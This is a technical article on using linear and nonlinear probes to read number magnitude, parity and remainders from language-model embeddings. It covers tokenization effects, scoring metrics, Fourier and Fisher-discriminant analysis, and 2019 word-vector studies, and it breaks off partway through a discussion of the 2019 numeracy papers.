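# Probing language models for numeric properties: magnitude, parity and divisibility

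## Numbers in a language model and what a probe measures

A probe is a small classifier or regression that researchers train on a language model's internal vectors to find out whether some property of the input can be read from them. Early probing work mostly concerned grammar, such as a word's part of speech or a sentence's tense. Numbers suit the method well because researchers can calculate the correct labels, such as whether 84 is even, instead of annotating them by hand.

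Suppose a probe takes a model's internal vector for "84" and outputs "even", and does equally well on other numbers that were absent from its training. This good score doesn't establish whether the model has computed that 84 is even, or whether the model's answer depends on what the probe found when someone asks it if 84 is even.

### From text to vectors

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are chunks of characters, and replaces each token with an ID number. In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) give the example of a common tokenizer that cuts "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces these with 359, 71 and 66291. The tokenizer also replaces the text "84" with an ID, so the model receives a number that has nothing to do with the value 84.

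The model then looks up the ID in a table that holds one learned vector for each token. This input vector is the token's embedding, or number embedding if the token stands for a number. It has 1,024 entries in the 300-million-parameter models that Fu, Zhou and colleagues trained for *Convergent Evolution* (2026).

Almost all current language models are transformers. Each transformer layer has an attention step, which brings in information from other token positions, and a feed-forward step, which transforms the vector at each position separately. In models that generate text, attention brings in information only from earlier positions. Each layer adds its output to the vector it received. The resulting vector is the hidden state, and the sequence of hidden states at one token position is the residual stream. After the last layer, a final linear map gives every token in the vocabulary a score,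 and the model turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. A 12-layer model therefore has 13 vectors for the token "84", the embedding and 12 hidden states, and a probe can take any of them as input.

All this assumes that "84" is one token, which depends on the tokenizer. Most tokenizers are based on byte pair encoding, a compression method that starts from single characters and keeps merging the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token until the vocabulary is full. Which numbers get their own token therefore depends on their frequency in the training text. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, note that 710 may get one while 711 does not. Fu and colleagues counted single tokens for 819 of the integers from 0 to 999 in GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. The blog post *Integer tokenization is insane* (2023) reports that every integer up to 521 has its own GPT-2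 token, as does every year from 1930 to 2020, presumably because people write dates so often.

Later tokenizers are more regular. Meta's Llama-3 gives each integer from 0 to 999 its own token and splits longer numbers into groups of three digits from the left, so 2164 becomes 216 and 4, as the follow-up post *Integer tokenization is now much less insane* (2024) describes. Other model families give every digit its own token.

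| Tokenizer | Integers 0–999 with their own token | 2249 | 2250 | 2251 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 819 | 2, 249 | 22, 50 | 225, 1 |
| Llama-3, GPT-4 | 1,000 | 224, 9 | 225, 0 | 225, 1 |
| Qwen, Gemma, Mistral | 10 | 2, 2, 4, 9 | 2, 2, 5, 0 | 2, 2, 5, 1 |

The way a tokenizer groups digits affects how accurately a model adds. Singh and Strouse gave GPT-3.5 additions of numbers with 7 to 9 digits, and it answered 75.6% correctly. When they put commas in the numbers, which forces the tokenizer to group digits from the right, accuracy rose to 97.8%. Other separators in the same places worked about as well, so the improvement probably isn't due to the familiar look of commas.

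Tokenization also affects what a probe can find. The last digit of a number is always in its last token, whichever tokenizer is used, but information about size can be spread across several tokens. In Llama-3, the token "225" begins both 2250 and 225000, and no single vector can reflect the size of either number until attention has combined its tokens. The number of tokens can also indicate size. According to the token counts in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026), 100 has one more token than 99 in Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and Phi, but the same number in Llama-3.

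### The properties

*Magnitude* is how large a number is. Researchers usually probe its logarithm, because the largest numbers would almost entirely determine the fit of a regression on raw values. The base-2 logarithm of 84 is about 6.4.

The *residue* of n mod T is the remainder when n is divided by T. For example, 84 is 4 mod 10, 4 mod 5 and 0 mod 7. *Parity*, whether a number is even or odd, is the residue mod 2. *Divisibility* by T means that the residue mod T is 0. It is a coarser property than the residue, since a number that is not divisible by 7 can have any of six residues mod 7.

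*Primality* differs from parity and divisibility by a fixed number in that no single remainder determines it. A prime is an integer above 1 with no divisors except 1 and itself. Certifying a number near 1,000 as prime by trial division requires ruling out eleven possible prime divisors, from 2 to 31. Primality is a useful test case because a probe that appears to detect it may be detecting an easier property that correlates with it, such as an odd last digit.

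### Training a probe

The researchers start from a finished model and leave its weights alone, which is what it means to call the vectors "frozen". Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, ran two LLaMA-2 models and Mistral-7B on questions of the form "What is the sum of a and b?", with numbers of 2 to 10 digits and 1,000 entries for each length. They saved the hidden states of all layers at every token position and fitted a separate probe for each layer. Each probe is a weighted sum of the entries of the hidden state h plus a constant, with weights w and constant c chosen to minimise

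Σ (log₂ x − w·h − c)² + λ‖w‖²

where x is the number and the last term penalises large weights. Statisticians call this ridge regression. Of the data, 80% served to fit the probes, 10% to check them along the way and 10% to score them.

The usual tool for residues is logistic regression. The probe computes T weighted sums, one for each possible remainder modulo T, and outputs the remainder with the largest sum. Fu and colleagues trained such probes on number embeddings with ten-fold cross-validation. They split the numbers into ten parts, trained on nine and scored on the tenth, and repeated this until they had scored every part once. They did this with three random seeds and averaged the 30 runs.

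The probe needs to be tested on held-out numbers. With 1,024 entries in each embedding and only 900 numbers to fit, a linear probe can match practically any labels on its training set, even ones assigned by coin toss, so a perfect training score is not evidence that the embeddings encode the property. The test numbers themselves need to be new to the probe, not just the sentences around them. There are only 90 two-digit integers, so a random split of 1,000 two-digit questions will put the same integers in both the training and test sets. Ten-digit integers are numerous enough to avoid this problem.

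Researchers must also choose which token position to probe. Zhu and colleagues read the first number at its last digit because the model can attend only to the current and earlier tokens, so at the "3" of 1234 it has received only 123. Fu and colleagues also probed the last token of each number, using its hidden state in a middle layer, for numbers up to 999,999.

A linear probe uses only weighted sums, while a nonlinear probe, typically a small neural network, can also detect more complicated arrangements of information. Zhu and colleagues tried a nonlinear probe with 256 intermediate units and found no clear advantage over the linear probe for magnitude. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the dispute over how powerful a probe should be. Some researchers want simple probes because a complex one may construct a feature that the model never uses. Others argue that the most complex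 probe gives the best estimate of how much information the vector holds.

The embedding of "84" identifies the token "84", which determines the number's parity, its residue mod 7 and all its other numeric properties. If a lookup table counts as a probe, then every model encodes every property of every number that has its own token, so the presence of the information is too weak a test. A more useful test is whether a simple probe can extract the property from the vectors and also predict it for numbers outside its training set.

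A property can be present even when a linear probe fails to find it. A vector containing only the number n would determine parity, but no cut-off on n separates even numbers from odd ones. The result also depends on how the researcher defines the property. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) describe a model trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes reached 62–75% accuracy when the property was "black stone or white stone", but 99% on the same model when it was "my stone or your stone". They conclude that a claim about linear representation has a definite meaning only when it specifies the model, layer, property and dataset.

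Some researchers look for Fourier spikes instead of using a probe. These are peaks in the frequency spectrum of the number embeddings, and they show a pattern that repeats every T numbers. A spike does not guarantee that a linear probe will succeed.

### Reading the scores

The standard score for magnitude is R squared, which is 1 minus the ratio of the probe's squared error to the squared error of always guessing the average. A probe that predicts perfectly scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0.

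When the numbers span a wide range, a probe can get a high R squared while recovering rather little about each number. If the numbers are spread evenly over lengths of 2 to 10 digits, and evenly within each length, a probe that recovered only the number of digits and guessed the average logarithm for that length would score about 0.99. Zhu and colleagues found high R squared values at every layer, but fewer than half of the predictions at any layer came within 1% of the true number.

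For classes the obvious score is accuracy, the share of correct outputs, but what counts as good depends on how many classes there are. Guessing gets 50% on parity and 10% on the last digit. Cohen's kappa rescales accuracy so that chance is 0 and perfection is 100%. With T equally common classes,

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

An accuracy of 55% gives a kappa of 10% for parity and 50% for the last digit. A kappa below 0 means the probe does worse than chance.

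Accuracy is most misleading for divisibility. Of the integers from 0 to 999, 143 are multiples of 7 (counting 0). A probe that always outputs "not divisible" has learned nothing about divisibility, but it is right on the other 857 integers and scores 85.7%. A probe that identifies 71 of the 143 multiples with no false positives scores 92.8%, only about seven points higher.

Kappa corrects this only in its general form, which replaces 1/T with the agreement expected by chance, given how often the probe outputs each class and how often each class occurs. The constant probe then gets 0 and the better one about 63%. The formula for two balanced classes would give the constant probe, with its 85.7% accuracy, a kappa of 71% even though it ignores its input. It is simpler to probe for all seven remainders. These are almost equally common, so the simple formula applies and constant guessing gets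 about 14% accuracy.

### Decoded, learned, used

The success of the probe that outputs "even" for 84 can be read as three different claims, each requiring a different kind of evidence.

The weakest claim is that parity is *decodable*, meaning that a probe predicts it on held-out numbers better than chance. This claim concerns the vectors and the probe together, and the probe's score is the evidence for it.

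A stronger claim is that the model learned parity during training. Belinkov notes that probes can extract a good deal even from networks with random weights, because the activations still carry information about the input. This is a serious problem when each digit is its own token. In Qwen, the last token of 84 is "4", which has the same embedding as the last token of 14 or 2164. Holding out 84 therefore doesn't test whether the probe generalises, since it was already trained on that vector and only needs to memorise ten cases. For this reason, a later section includes baselines that give the same probe an untrained network or the raw digits. Llama-3 provides a better test because it has a single token for 84, whose embedding started as random values unrelated to the digits 8 and 4. If a probe fitted to the embeddings of other numbers reliably predicts the parity of held-out numbers such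 as 84, training must have arranged the embeddings to make that possible.

Most readers care whether the model *uses* parity, meaning that changing how the model represents parity changes its answer as predicted. Belinkov's central criticism of probing is that it cannot show this. Researchers train the probe separately from the model, and the probe finds a correlation between the vectors and the property, but the property may play no part in the model's predictions.

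Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, give a clear example from outside arithmetic. They trained small transformers on strings of nested brackets, where the model must close each bracket with the right partner. A probe could read the nesting depth from the residual stream, with a correlation of about 0.67 between predicted and true depth on the harder versions of the task. Deleting the directions that carried depth did not reduce accuracy on those versions. Blocking the single attention link from a closing bracket to its partner cut accuracy on long-distance pairs by about 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for a randomly chosen link. The evidence isn't conclusive, because further tests suggested that the depth and distance signals do help to direct attention. Unchanged accuracy after a deletion is therefore weaker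 evidence than it seems that a model doesn't use the deleted information. The models also had only two layers.

Conversely, a poor probe score does not prove that a model ignores a property. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that, in vision models that count objects, probes recover little about the count from some middle-layer vectors, although swapping those vectors changes the model's answer.

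Evidence that a model uses the parity of 84 would have to come from an intervention. For instance, researchers could alter the part of the hidden state that carries parity, leave size unchanged, and check whether the answer to "Is 84 even?" changes to "no". The result would hold only for that question, since a model could use parity there and ignore it when comparing 84 with 90. The model could also get "even" from another cue, such as a memorised phrase, without using the parity that the probe detects.

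## What the mathematics says a linear probe can find

Whether a linear probe can find a remainder depends on how the number is represented. Given the digits of 84, a probe can get parity from the 4 alone, but no weighting of the digits gives the remainder on division by 3 for every number. A language model turns digits into learned vectors, so whether a probe can find the remainder there depends on how those vectors are arranged.

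### Remainders from digits

Write n = d₀ + 10d₁ + 100d₂ + …, where d₀ is the last digit, d₁ the tens digit and so on. When n is divided by m, its remainder stays the same if each power of ten in this sum is replaced by that power's remainder on division by m. Since 2, 5 and 10 divide 10 and all higher powers, only the last digit affects the remainder for these divisors. For 4, 10 leaves remainder 2 and all higher powers leave 0, so only the last two digits matter. Every power of ten leaves remainder 1 on division by 3 or 9, so n has the same remainder as the sum of its digits. For 7, the remainders of the powers, starting with 1 for the last digit, are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and then repeat. None of them is 0, so every digit matters.

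| T | n has the same remainder as | For 84 | Can a linear probe on one-hot digits be perfect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 10 | d₀ | 4, so 0, 4 and 4 | yes |
| 4 | d₀ + 2d₁ | 20, so 0 | no |
| 8 | d₀ + 2d₁ + 4d₂ | 20, so 4 | no |
| 3, 9 | d₀ + d₁ + d₂ + … | 12, so 0 and 3 | no |
| 6 | d₀ + 4(d₁ + d₂ + …) | 36, so 0 | no |
| 7 | d₀ + 3d₁ + 2d₂ + 6d₃ + … | 28, so 0 | no |

These rules are specific to base ten. In *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026) trained transformers on numbers in several bases. In base 8, a number's last digit is its remainder mod 8.

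The last column of the table concerns digits in one-hot form, which means ten entries for each position, with a 1 for the digit that occurs there and 0 for the other nine. A weighted sum of such entries amounts to looking up one value per digit and adding the values. For a two-digit number with tens digit a and units digit b, the probe's score for remainder c is

f(c, a) + g(c, b)

where f and g are tables that training can fill in any way. For parity, g can hold a 1 wherever the digit b has remainder c, and f can be all zeros.

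No tables work for every number mod 3. The proof needs only school algebra and doesn't come from a paper, and the same goes for the other digit arguments here. Allow only the digits 0, 1 and 2, which leaves nine pairs from 00 to 22. Let r be the correct remainder of a pair and s the next one, with 0 following 2. A perfect probe must satisfy, for each pair,

f(r, a) + g(r, b) > f(s, a) + g(s, b)

When all nine inequalities are added, the two sides are equal. For a fixed tens digit a, r and s each take all three values once as b runs through 0, 1 and 2, so both sides contain f(0, a) + f(1, a) + f(2, a). The g terms match in the same way, so each side is the sum of all 18 table entries. The nine strict inequalities therefore can't all hold, and at least one of the nine pairs must get a wrong answer.

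A linear probe still fails if it only has to detect whether the number is divisible by 3. Its single score would have to be positive for 00, 12 and 21 and negative for 01, 10 and 22. Each trio uses 0, 1 and 2 once in each position, so the two trios have the same total score, which can't be both positive and negative. The nine-pair proof also works for 7 and 9 (with digits from 0 to T − 1) and for 6 (with units digits 0, 2 and 4).

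A linear probe fails on mod 4 for a related reason. The numbers 00, 02, 10 and 12 have remainders 0, 2, 2 and 0. To classify them correctly, the probe's score for remainder 0 minus its score for remainder 2 must be positive for 00 and 12 and negative for 02 and 10. But both pairs contain the same digits in the same positions, so this difference has the same total over each pair. This is the exclusive-or problem, in which the answer depends on whether exactly one of two conditions holds, here an odd tens digit and a last digit of 2. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert made the problem famous in 1969 as a limit of single-layer perceptrons. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) also proves this limit by adding inequalities, and warns against reading it as a limit on networks with several layers. A transformer has several layers, so it can compute what a linear probe on its input can't.

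A larger modulus T can be easier for a linear probe. For n mod 100, a probe on one-hot digits has a hundred outputs, and it can give the output "84" one point for a tens digit of 8 and another for a units digit of 4. Only the correct output gets both points, so the probe can be perfect. A linear probe on the same digits can't be perfect at mod 4, even though n mod 100 determines n mod 4, because it can't sort the hundred outputs into four groups.

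A probe can also get a respectable score from partial knowledge. If it knows n mod S, where S divides T, and guesses the rest, it is right in S/T of cases, which gives

κ = (S − 1) / (T − 1)

A probe that uses only parity can therefore reach a kappa of 33% on mod 4. Fu and colleagues report a similar kappa (34.9%) for their own Transformer, so this score isn't evidence that the embeddings contain more than parity.

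When a model reads one digit per token, a probe's success on mod 3 or 7 would be better evidence of computation than its success on parity, which depends only on the last digit.

### Waves and circles

Trained models often represent numbers as mixtures of waves. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues found that different model families learn equivalent wave-like number embeddings (*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*).

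The simplest such wave is cos(πn), which is 1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones. A vector with this entry gives parity to any probe with a cut-off at 0. For a general T, the corresponding feature is a point on a circle with the coordinates

x = cos(2πn/T), y = sin(2πn/T)

so that the point returns to its starting place every T numbers. With T = 10, the number 84 makes 8.4 turns and ends at 144 degrees, the same place as 4, 14 and 24.

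A linear probe can read the remainder from the circle perfectly. It scores each remainder r with the weighted sum cos(2πr/T)·x + sin(2πr/T)·y, which equals cos(2π(n − r)/T). The correct remainder scores 1 and all others score less. The gap between the top two scores is 0.69 for T = 5, 0.19 for T = 10 and only 0.002 for T = 100, so a little noise is enough to cause errors when T is large. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) instead uses ridge regression to predict such coordinates from the hidden state, then picks the remainder whose point lies nearest.

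A linear probe can't reliably read the remainders for T's smaller divisors from the circle for T alone. On the circle for T = 10, even and odd numbers alternate, and a straight line can only cut the circle into two arcs, so the best line classifies the parity of 6 of the 10 points correctly. A linear probe on a vector containing only this circle could identify the last digit without error but would do only slightly better than chance on parity.

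A linear probe can find a number's remainder mod 10 from features for its remainders mod 2 and mod 5. Those two remainders together determine the remainder mod 10 (an instance of the Chinese remainder theorem), and adding the scores from the two features singles out the right one of the ten possibilities. Hwang, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Prime Fourier Embeddings*, designed number embeddings on this principle, with one cosine and sine pair for each prime. The principle applies to moduli without repeated prime factors, but not to 4, because a wave with period 2 has the same value at 0 and at 2.

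Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, modelled the hidden state of a number a in three language models as a linear map of

a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

They call this a generalised helix because the number's representation moves along a line while it goes round the circles. Size and remainders have their own coordinates, so a linear probe could read both as long as the map keeps them separate.

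In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) had earlier found waves in the scores that a GPT-2 model, fine-tuned on addition, gives to possible answers. For 15 + 93, a wave with period 2 raises the scores of all even numbers. A wave with period 520 favours numbers near the answer, 108, but is too broad to pick it out. The sum of a few such waves peaks at the correct answer.

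### The spectrum and the class means

To look for waves in number embeddings, researchers use the discrete Fourier transform. For the embeddings e(0), …, e(N − 1) it is

F(ν) = (1/√N) Σ e(n) exp(−2πiνn)

where the frequency ν is the number of cycles per step from one number to the next. The power at ν is ‖F(ν)‖², summed over all entries of the vector. For ν = 1/2 the exponential factor is 1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones, so F(1/2) is just the sum of the even embeddings minus the sum of the odd ones, divided by √N. If it is zero and there are as many even as odd numbers, the two groups have the same average embedding.

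Fu and colleagues extend this to every T that divides N. They write μᵣ for the average embedding of the numbers with remainder r (the class mean) and μ for the average of all the embeddings, and define two matrices:

S_B = average over r of (μᵣ − μ)(μᵣ − μ)ᵀ

S_W = average over n of (e(n) − μᵣ)(e(n) − μᵣ)ᵀ, where r is the remainder of n

S_B, the between-class scatter, describes how far apart the class means are. S_W, the within-class scatter, describes how much numbers with the same remainder differ. The harmonic power Φ_T is the total power at the frequencies 1/T, 2/T, …, (T − 1)/T. It includes frequencies other than 1/T because a pattern can repeat every T numbers without being a simple wave. For example, a pattern that repeats every 5 numbers can contain a wave with period 2.5, one of the periods Zhou and colleagues found.

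Harmonic power turns out to measure exactly how far apart the class means are. In the sum for F(ℓ/T), all numbers with remainder r have the same exponential factor, and their embeddings add up to (N/T)μᵣ. So

F(ℓ/T) = (√N/T) Σᵣ μᵣ exp(−2πiℓr/T)

and the individual numbers affect it only through the class means. By Parseval's theorem, the squared lengths of these T sums over r, without the factor √N/T, add up to T times Σᵣ ‖μᵣ‖². This gives

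‖F(0)‖² + Φ_T = (N/T²) · T · Σᵣ ‖μᵣ‖² = N · (average of ‖μᵣ‖²)

Since F(0) = √N μ, subtracting ‖F(0)‖² = N‖μ‖² leaves

Φ_T = N · (average of ‖μᵣ − μ‖²) = N · Tr(S_B)

where the trace Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Hence Tr(S_B) = Φ_T/N. The second remark in the paper has the N on the wrong side and prints Φ_T = Tr(S_B)/N, but the appendix has it right.

The rest of the power, excluding frequency 0, adds up to N · Tr(S_W). For a parity probe, everything else in the embedding therefore counts as scatter, including the low-frequency components that encode magnitude.

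The identity requires T to divide N. For the integers from 0 to 999, it is exact when T is 2, 4, 5, 8 or 10. Researchers would have to drop one number for T = 3 or 9, and six numbers for T = 7.

### Why a spike is not enough

Fu and colleagues prove that embeddings can have as much harmonic power as one likes while no linear classifier gets more than a sliver above chance. Their construction uses embeddings with a single entry. Write n = r + mT, so that r is the remainder and m counts the complete blocks of T numbers below n, and set

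e(n) = Ar + Bm

When T = 5 and N = 25, r and m both run from 0 to 4. For any B, the class means are spaced A apart, and the harmonic power Φ₅ is 50 when A = 1.

With B = 0.1, the five numbers with remainder 0 lie between 0 and 0.4, those with remainder 1 between 1 and 1.4, and so on, so a linear probe can classify all 25 correctly. With B = 5, the embedding is r + 5m, which equals n, and the remainders along the line repeat in the order 0, 1, 2, 3, 4. A linear classifier with five outputs can cut a line into at most five intervals, one per output. Within an interval, every complete run of five numbers contains one correct answer, and each of the four cuts can add at most one more. The maximum is therefore 5 + 4 = 9 out of 25, or 36%, compared with 20% by chance. A classifier reaches it by placing the cuts after 5, 11, 17 and 23. The excess over chance is (T − 1)/N, so it shrinks as N grows.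 For T = 10 and N = 1,000, the maximum accuracy is 10.9%.

This example has harmonic power but no spike. A spike has to stand out from the neighbouring frequencies, and the spectrum of e(n) = n falls smoothly from low frequencies to high ones.

A real spike in the spectrum can be of little use to a probe. For example, one entry of the embedding might contain parity as +1 or −1, plus random variation with a standard deviation of 10. Across 1,000 numbers, the power at frequency 1/2 is about 1,100, against a background of about 100. But a probe that classifies a single number has to separate two values that differ by 2 when the standard deviation is 10, and if the variation is normally distributed, it gets about 54% right. The spectrum pools all 1,000 numbers, so the noise largely averages out, while the probe classifies each number separately.

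How useful a spike in the power spectrum is for a probe depends on which entries of the embedding hold the other variation. Suppose the parity entry varies with a standard deviation of 10, and a second entry, which has no parity signal, varies with a standard deviation of only 0.1. Swapping the two standard deviations leaves the power spectrum unchanged, because it sums over all entries, but lets a probe read parity almost without error.

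The usual measure for this is Fisher's discriminant, a ratio from the 1930s. For a direction v in the embedding space it divides the spread of the class means along v by the scatter within classes along v. Its maximum over all directions is λ_max(S_W⁻¹S_B), where λ_max and λ_min stand for the largest and smallest eigenvalues of a matrix. Fu and colleagues show that

Φ_T / (N(T − 1)·λ_max(S_W)) ≤ λ_max(S_W⁻¹S_B) ≤ Φ_T / (N·λ_min(S_W))

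For the upper bound, the spread of the class means along any direction is at most Tr(S_B), and the within-class scatter is at least λ_min(S_W). For the lower bound, the class means differ in at most T − 1 independent directions, so one of them has at least 1/(T − 1) of the total spread, and the within-class scatter along it is at most λ_max(S_W).

The two bounds differ by a factor of (T − 1)·cond(S_W), where the condition number cond(S_W) is λ_max(S_W)/λ_min(S_W). In the two-entry example, the condition number is 100/0.01 = 10,000, and the bounds are 0.01 and 100. Both are attained, the lower one when the large variation is in the parity entry and the upper one after the swap. When the condition number is large, a property may still be readable, depending on whether its signal lies along a direction with large or small variation. The spectrum alone doesn't settle this. Fu and colleagues use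 the condition number to explain why an LSTM, an older recurrent type of network, has spikes but no readable remainders.

The bounds require an invertible within-class scatter matrix, so the embeddings can have at most N − T entries. The embeddings in the models that Fu and colleagues trained have 1,024 entries for 1,000 numbers, so λ_min(S_W) is zero and the upper bound is infinite unless the embeddings are projected to fewer dimensions. Perfect separation of the training numbers is also common in that many dimensions. In *RAPTOR* (2026), a linear classifier fitted to the hidden states of a 28-layer model for six text datasets separated the training examples perfectly in 152 of 168 cases.

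Fisher's ratio also concerns only the single best direction, which is enough for parity but not for ten classes. Suppose an embedding contains only cos(πn) and a little noise. The parity wave has frequency 1/2, or 5/10, so it counts fully towards Φ₁₀, and the ratio is enormous because the noise is tiny. A probe for the last digit still gets only about 20% accuracy, because the embedding only separates even digits from odd ones.

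### Does zero power mean chance?

Fu and colleagues also claim, in the necessity part of the theorem and on their project page, that embeddings with Φ_T = 0 have no between-class scatter and that every linear probe for the remainder therefore performs at chance. The claim about scatter follows from Tr(S_B) = Φ_T/N, because the average squared distance between the class means and μ can be zero only if the means all coincide, but the claim about probes is too strong as stated.

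If all class means are equal, a logistic regression fitted to equally common classes does no better than chance on the same data. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing concepts from embeddings, contains the proof. When the means are equal, any weighted sum of an embedding's entries has the same average in every class. For a convex loss, such as the one logistic regression minimises, the average loss within a class is at least the loss at the average score (Jensen's inequality). So a probe whose scores vary can't have a lower loss than one that always outputs those averages. That constant probe gives every input the same answer, which is right 1/T of the time with T equally common classes.

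The same paper proves the converse for logistic regression. If the best fit is a constant, the class means are equal. Any nonzero harmonic power therefore lets a logistic regression achieve at least slightly lower loss than a constant, although the gain in accuracy may be negligible, as with the embedding e(n) = n.

The claim about every linear probe does not hold for accuracy, because accuracy is not a convex loss. Suppose the numbers 0 to 5 have embeddings with a single entry, which is −1, −1 and 2 for the three even numbers and 0 for all three odd ones. Both means are 0, so Φ₂ = 0, and logistic regression gives every number a 50% probability of being even. But a person who sets the cut-off by hand at −0.5 and calls everything below it even gets 5 of the 6 right, missing only the even number whose embedding is 2.

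One-hot digits are a less artificial case. Among the nine pairs made from 0, 1 and 2, each remainder mod 3 occurs exactly once with every digit in each position, so the three class means are identical and a fitted logistic regression scores at chance. A hand-set linear classifier can get 7 of the 9 right by using the sum of the two digits. It answers "1" for a sum of 0 or 1, "2" for a sum of 2, and "0" for anything larger, and is wrong only for 00 and 22. With all ten digits, the class means are still almost equal. For example, of the 100 numbers below 1,000 that end in 4, 34 have remainder 1 mod 3 and 33 have each of the other two. A fitted linear probe on raw digits should therefore score close to chance on mod 3, even though better linear rules may exist.

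He, Li and colleagues (2026) make the corresponding point about AUROC in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*. AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other. A linear score can have an AUROC other than 0.5 even when the class means are equal, although a logistic probe fitted to its optimum has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on its training data. In the example with six numbers, ranking lower values first puts an even number above an odd one in 6 of 9 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.67.

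Fu and colleagues use logistic regressions as probes, so the gap in the claim has little effect on their experiments. It matters more for anyone who wants to infer from a flat spectrum that a model can't read a remainder linearly, because the model's own weights need not come from fitting a logistic regression to that remainder.

A spectrum that looks flat is even weaker evidence, because the theorem requires the power to be exactly zero. For example, an embedding of the numbers from 0 to 999 could have two entries, n and 0.01·cos(πn). At frequency 1/2, the first entry contributes a power of 250 and the second only 0.1, too little to notice on a plot. Yet a probe that is free to use large weights can read parity from the second entry without error. A probe with a strong penalty on large weights, like the λ‖w‖² term in ridge regression, could miss parity unless the researcher first rescales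 the entries to the same spread.

In cross-validation, equal means over all the numbers don't imply equal means in each part. Suppose the even and odd means agree overall, and a researcher trains a probe on nine balanced tenths of the numbers. Any difference between the two means in the training part appears in the held-out tenth with the opposite sign and nine times the size. A probe that relies on the training difference will on average push the held-out numbers towards the wrong class, so its kappa can fall below zero even if the code is correct.

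## Reading a number's size from hidden states

A linear probe can read a number's size more easily than its remainder after division. It needs only one direction in the vectors along which numbers are ordered by size, without the repeating pattern that remainders follow. Researchers looked for such directions in 2019 in word vectors that predate today's large language models, and two papers from that year reported nearly opposite conclusions.

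### Word vectors in 2019

In *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?*, Wallace, Wang and colleagues (2019) started from NAQANet, a model that answers questions about a paragraph, such as a football game report. Its overall F1, which measures overlap with the correct answer on a scale of 0 to 100, was only 49.2. It reached 89.0 on questions about which of two things is larger, although its training included no labels for the size or order of numbers. The information had to come from the model's input vectors, so Wallace and colleagues probed vectors of that kind directly.

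The comparison covered four well-known sources of vectors. Word2vec and GloVe learn one fixed vector for each word from the words that occur near it. ELMo, a recurrent language model, builds its vectors from a word's characters. BERT, Google's 2018 transformer, splits words and numbers into sub-word pieces.

The probes had three tasks. In *list maximum*, the probe receives the vectors of five numbers and picks the largest, so random guessing is right 20% of the time. The five numbers are close together, with a standard deviation of about 10 when the range is 0 to 9,999. In *decoding*, the probe outputs the value of a single number, and in *addition* it outputs the sum of two. The probe was a small recurrent network for list maximum and a three-layer network for the other two tasks. Wallace and colleagues trained each probe on a random 80% of the integers in a range, tested it on the other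 20%, and averaged the results over five such splits. Each cell below gives the result for 0 to 999 and then for 0 to 9,999, as accuracy for list maximum and root mean squared error for decoding and addition.

| Vectors | List maximum, accuracy | Decoding, error | Addition, error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 23%, 21% | 293, 2,883 | 410, 4,389 |
| word2vec | 78%, 71% | 19, 333 | 21, 210 |
| GloVe | 78%, 72% | 14, 174 | 17, 180 |
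| ELMo | 88%, 76% | 13, 62 | 16, 46 |
| BERT | 62%, 52% | 29, 432 | 68, 455 |

Always guessing the average of the integers from 0 to 999 would give an error of 289, about the same as the probe's error on random vectors. With GloVe, the probe's error falls to 14. Linear regression did somewhat worse than the network on this range, with errors of 29 for word2vec, 23 for GloVe, 22 for ELMo and 64 for BERT. These errors correspond to an R squared of about 0.99 for the first three and 0.95 for BERT. A single direction therefore contains most of the information about size, but BERT's error of 64 is too large to separate 500 from 550.

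Wallace and colleagues suspect that BERT did worse because its tokenizer can split two numbers of similar value in very different ways. ELMo has an advantage because it reads the digits. The later section on untrained networks discusses how much of ELMo's score comes from training.

Part of the decoding error comes from the probe, not the vectors. When Wallace and colleagues gave the network a number's base-10 logarithm instead of an embedding, its error on 0 to 9,999 was still 276, more than four times the error with ELMo. Results on the list task also suggest this. With GloVe, the probe picked the largest of five close numbers 72% of the time, even though the decoding error of 174 is many times the spread within a list. Perhaps the errors for neighbouring numbers are similar and cancel in a comparison.

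The probes did much worse outside their training range. After training on integers from −500 to 500, the probe on BERT's vectors gave almost every larger number a value near the top of that range. With word2vec, the predictions fell as the numbers grew. Other probes were trained to find the largest number in a list, using numbers from 0 to 150. On numbers from 151 to 160, they got 14% right with word2vec, 19% with GloVe, 35% with BERT and 65% with ELMo. When the test numbers went up to 200, ELMo's score fell to 38%. NAQANet had the same weakness. When Wallace and colleagues multiplied the numbers in its input paragraphs by factors of 11 to 100, its F1 on questions about the longest or shortest item dropped from 67.7 to 32.0.

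The failures above 500 don't show whether the number line in the vectors ends there or the probe just can't extrapolate. A probe that had found a number line should have been able to continue along it, but neural networks generally extrapolate badly.

### Why the two papers disagreed

Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Numeracy in Word Embeddings*, trained no probe for their main tests. They measured how similar the vectors of different numbers are, using the cosine of the angle between them, in GloVe, FastText and several versions of skip-gram (the method behind word2vec). The tests of magnitude came in three grades:

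- In the broad test, 3 has to be closer to 4 than to 1,000,000. The best model passed 96.4% of such tests.
- In the strict test, 3 has to be closer to 4 than to 5. The best score was 62.9%, and guessing gets about 50%.
- In the hardest test, 4 has to be the nearest of all numbers to 3. The best score was 18.4%.

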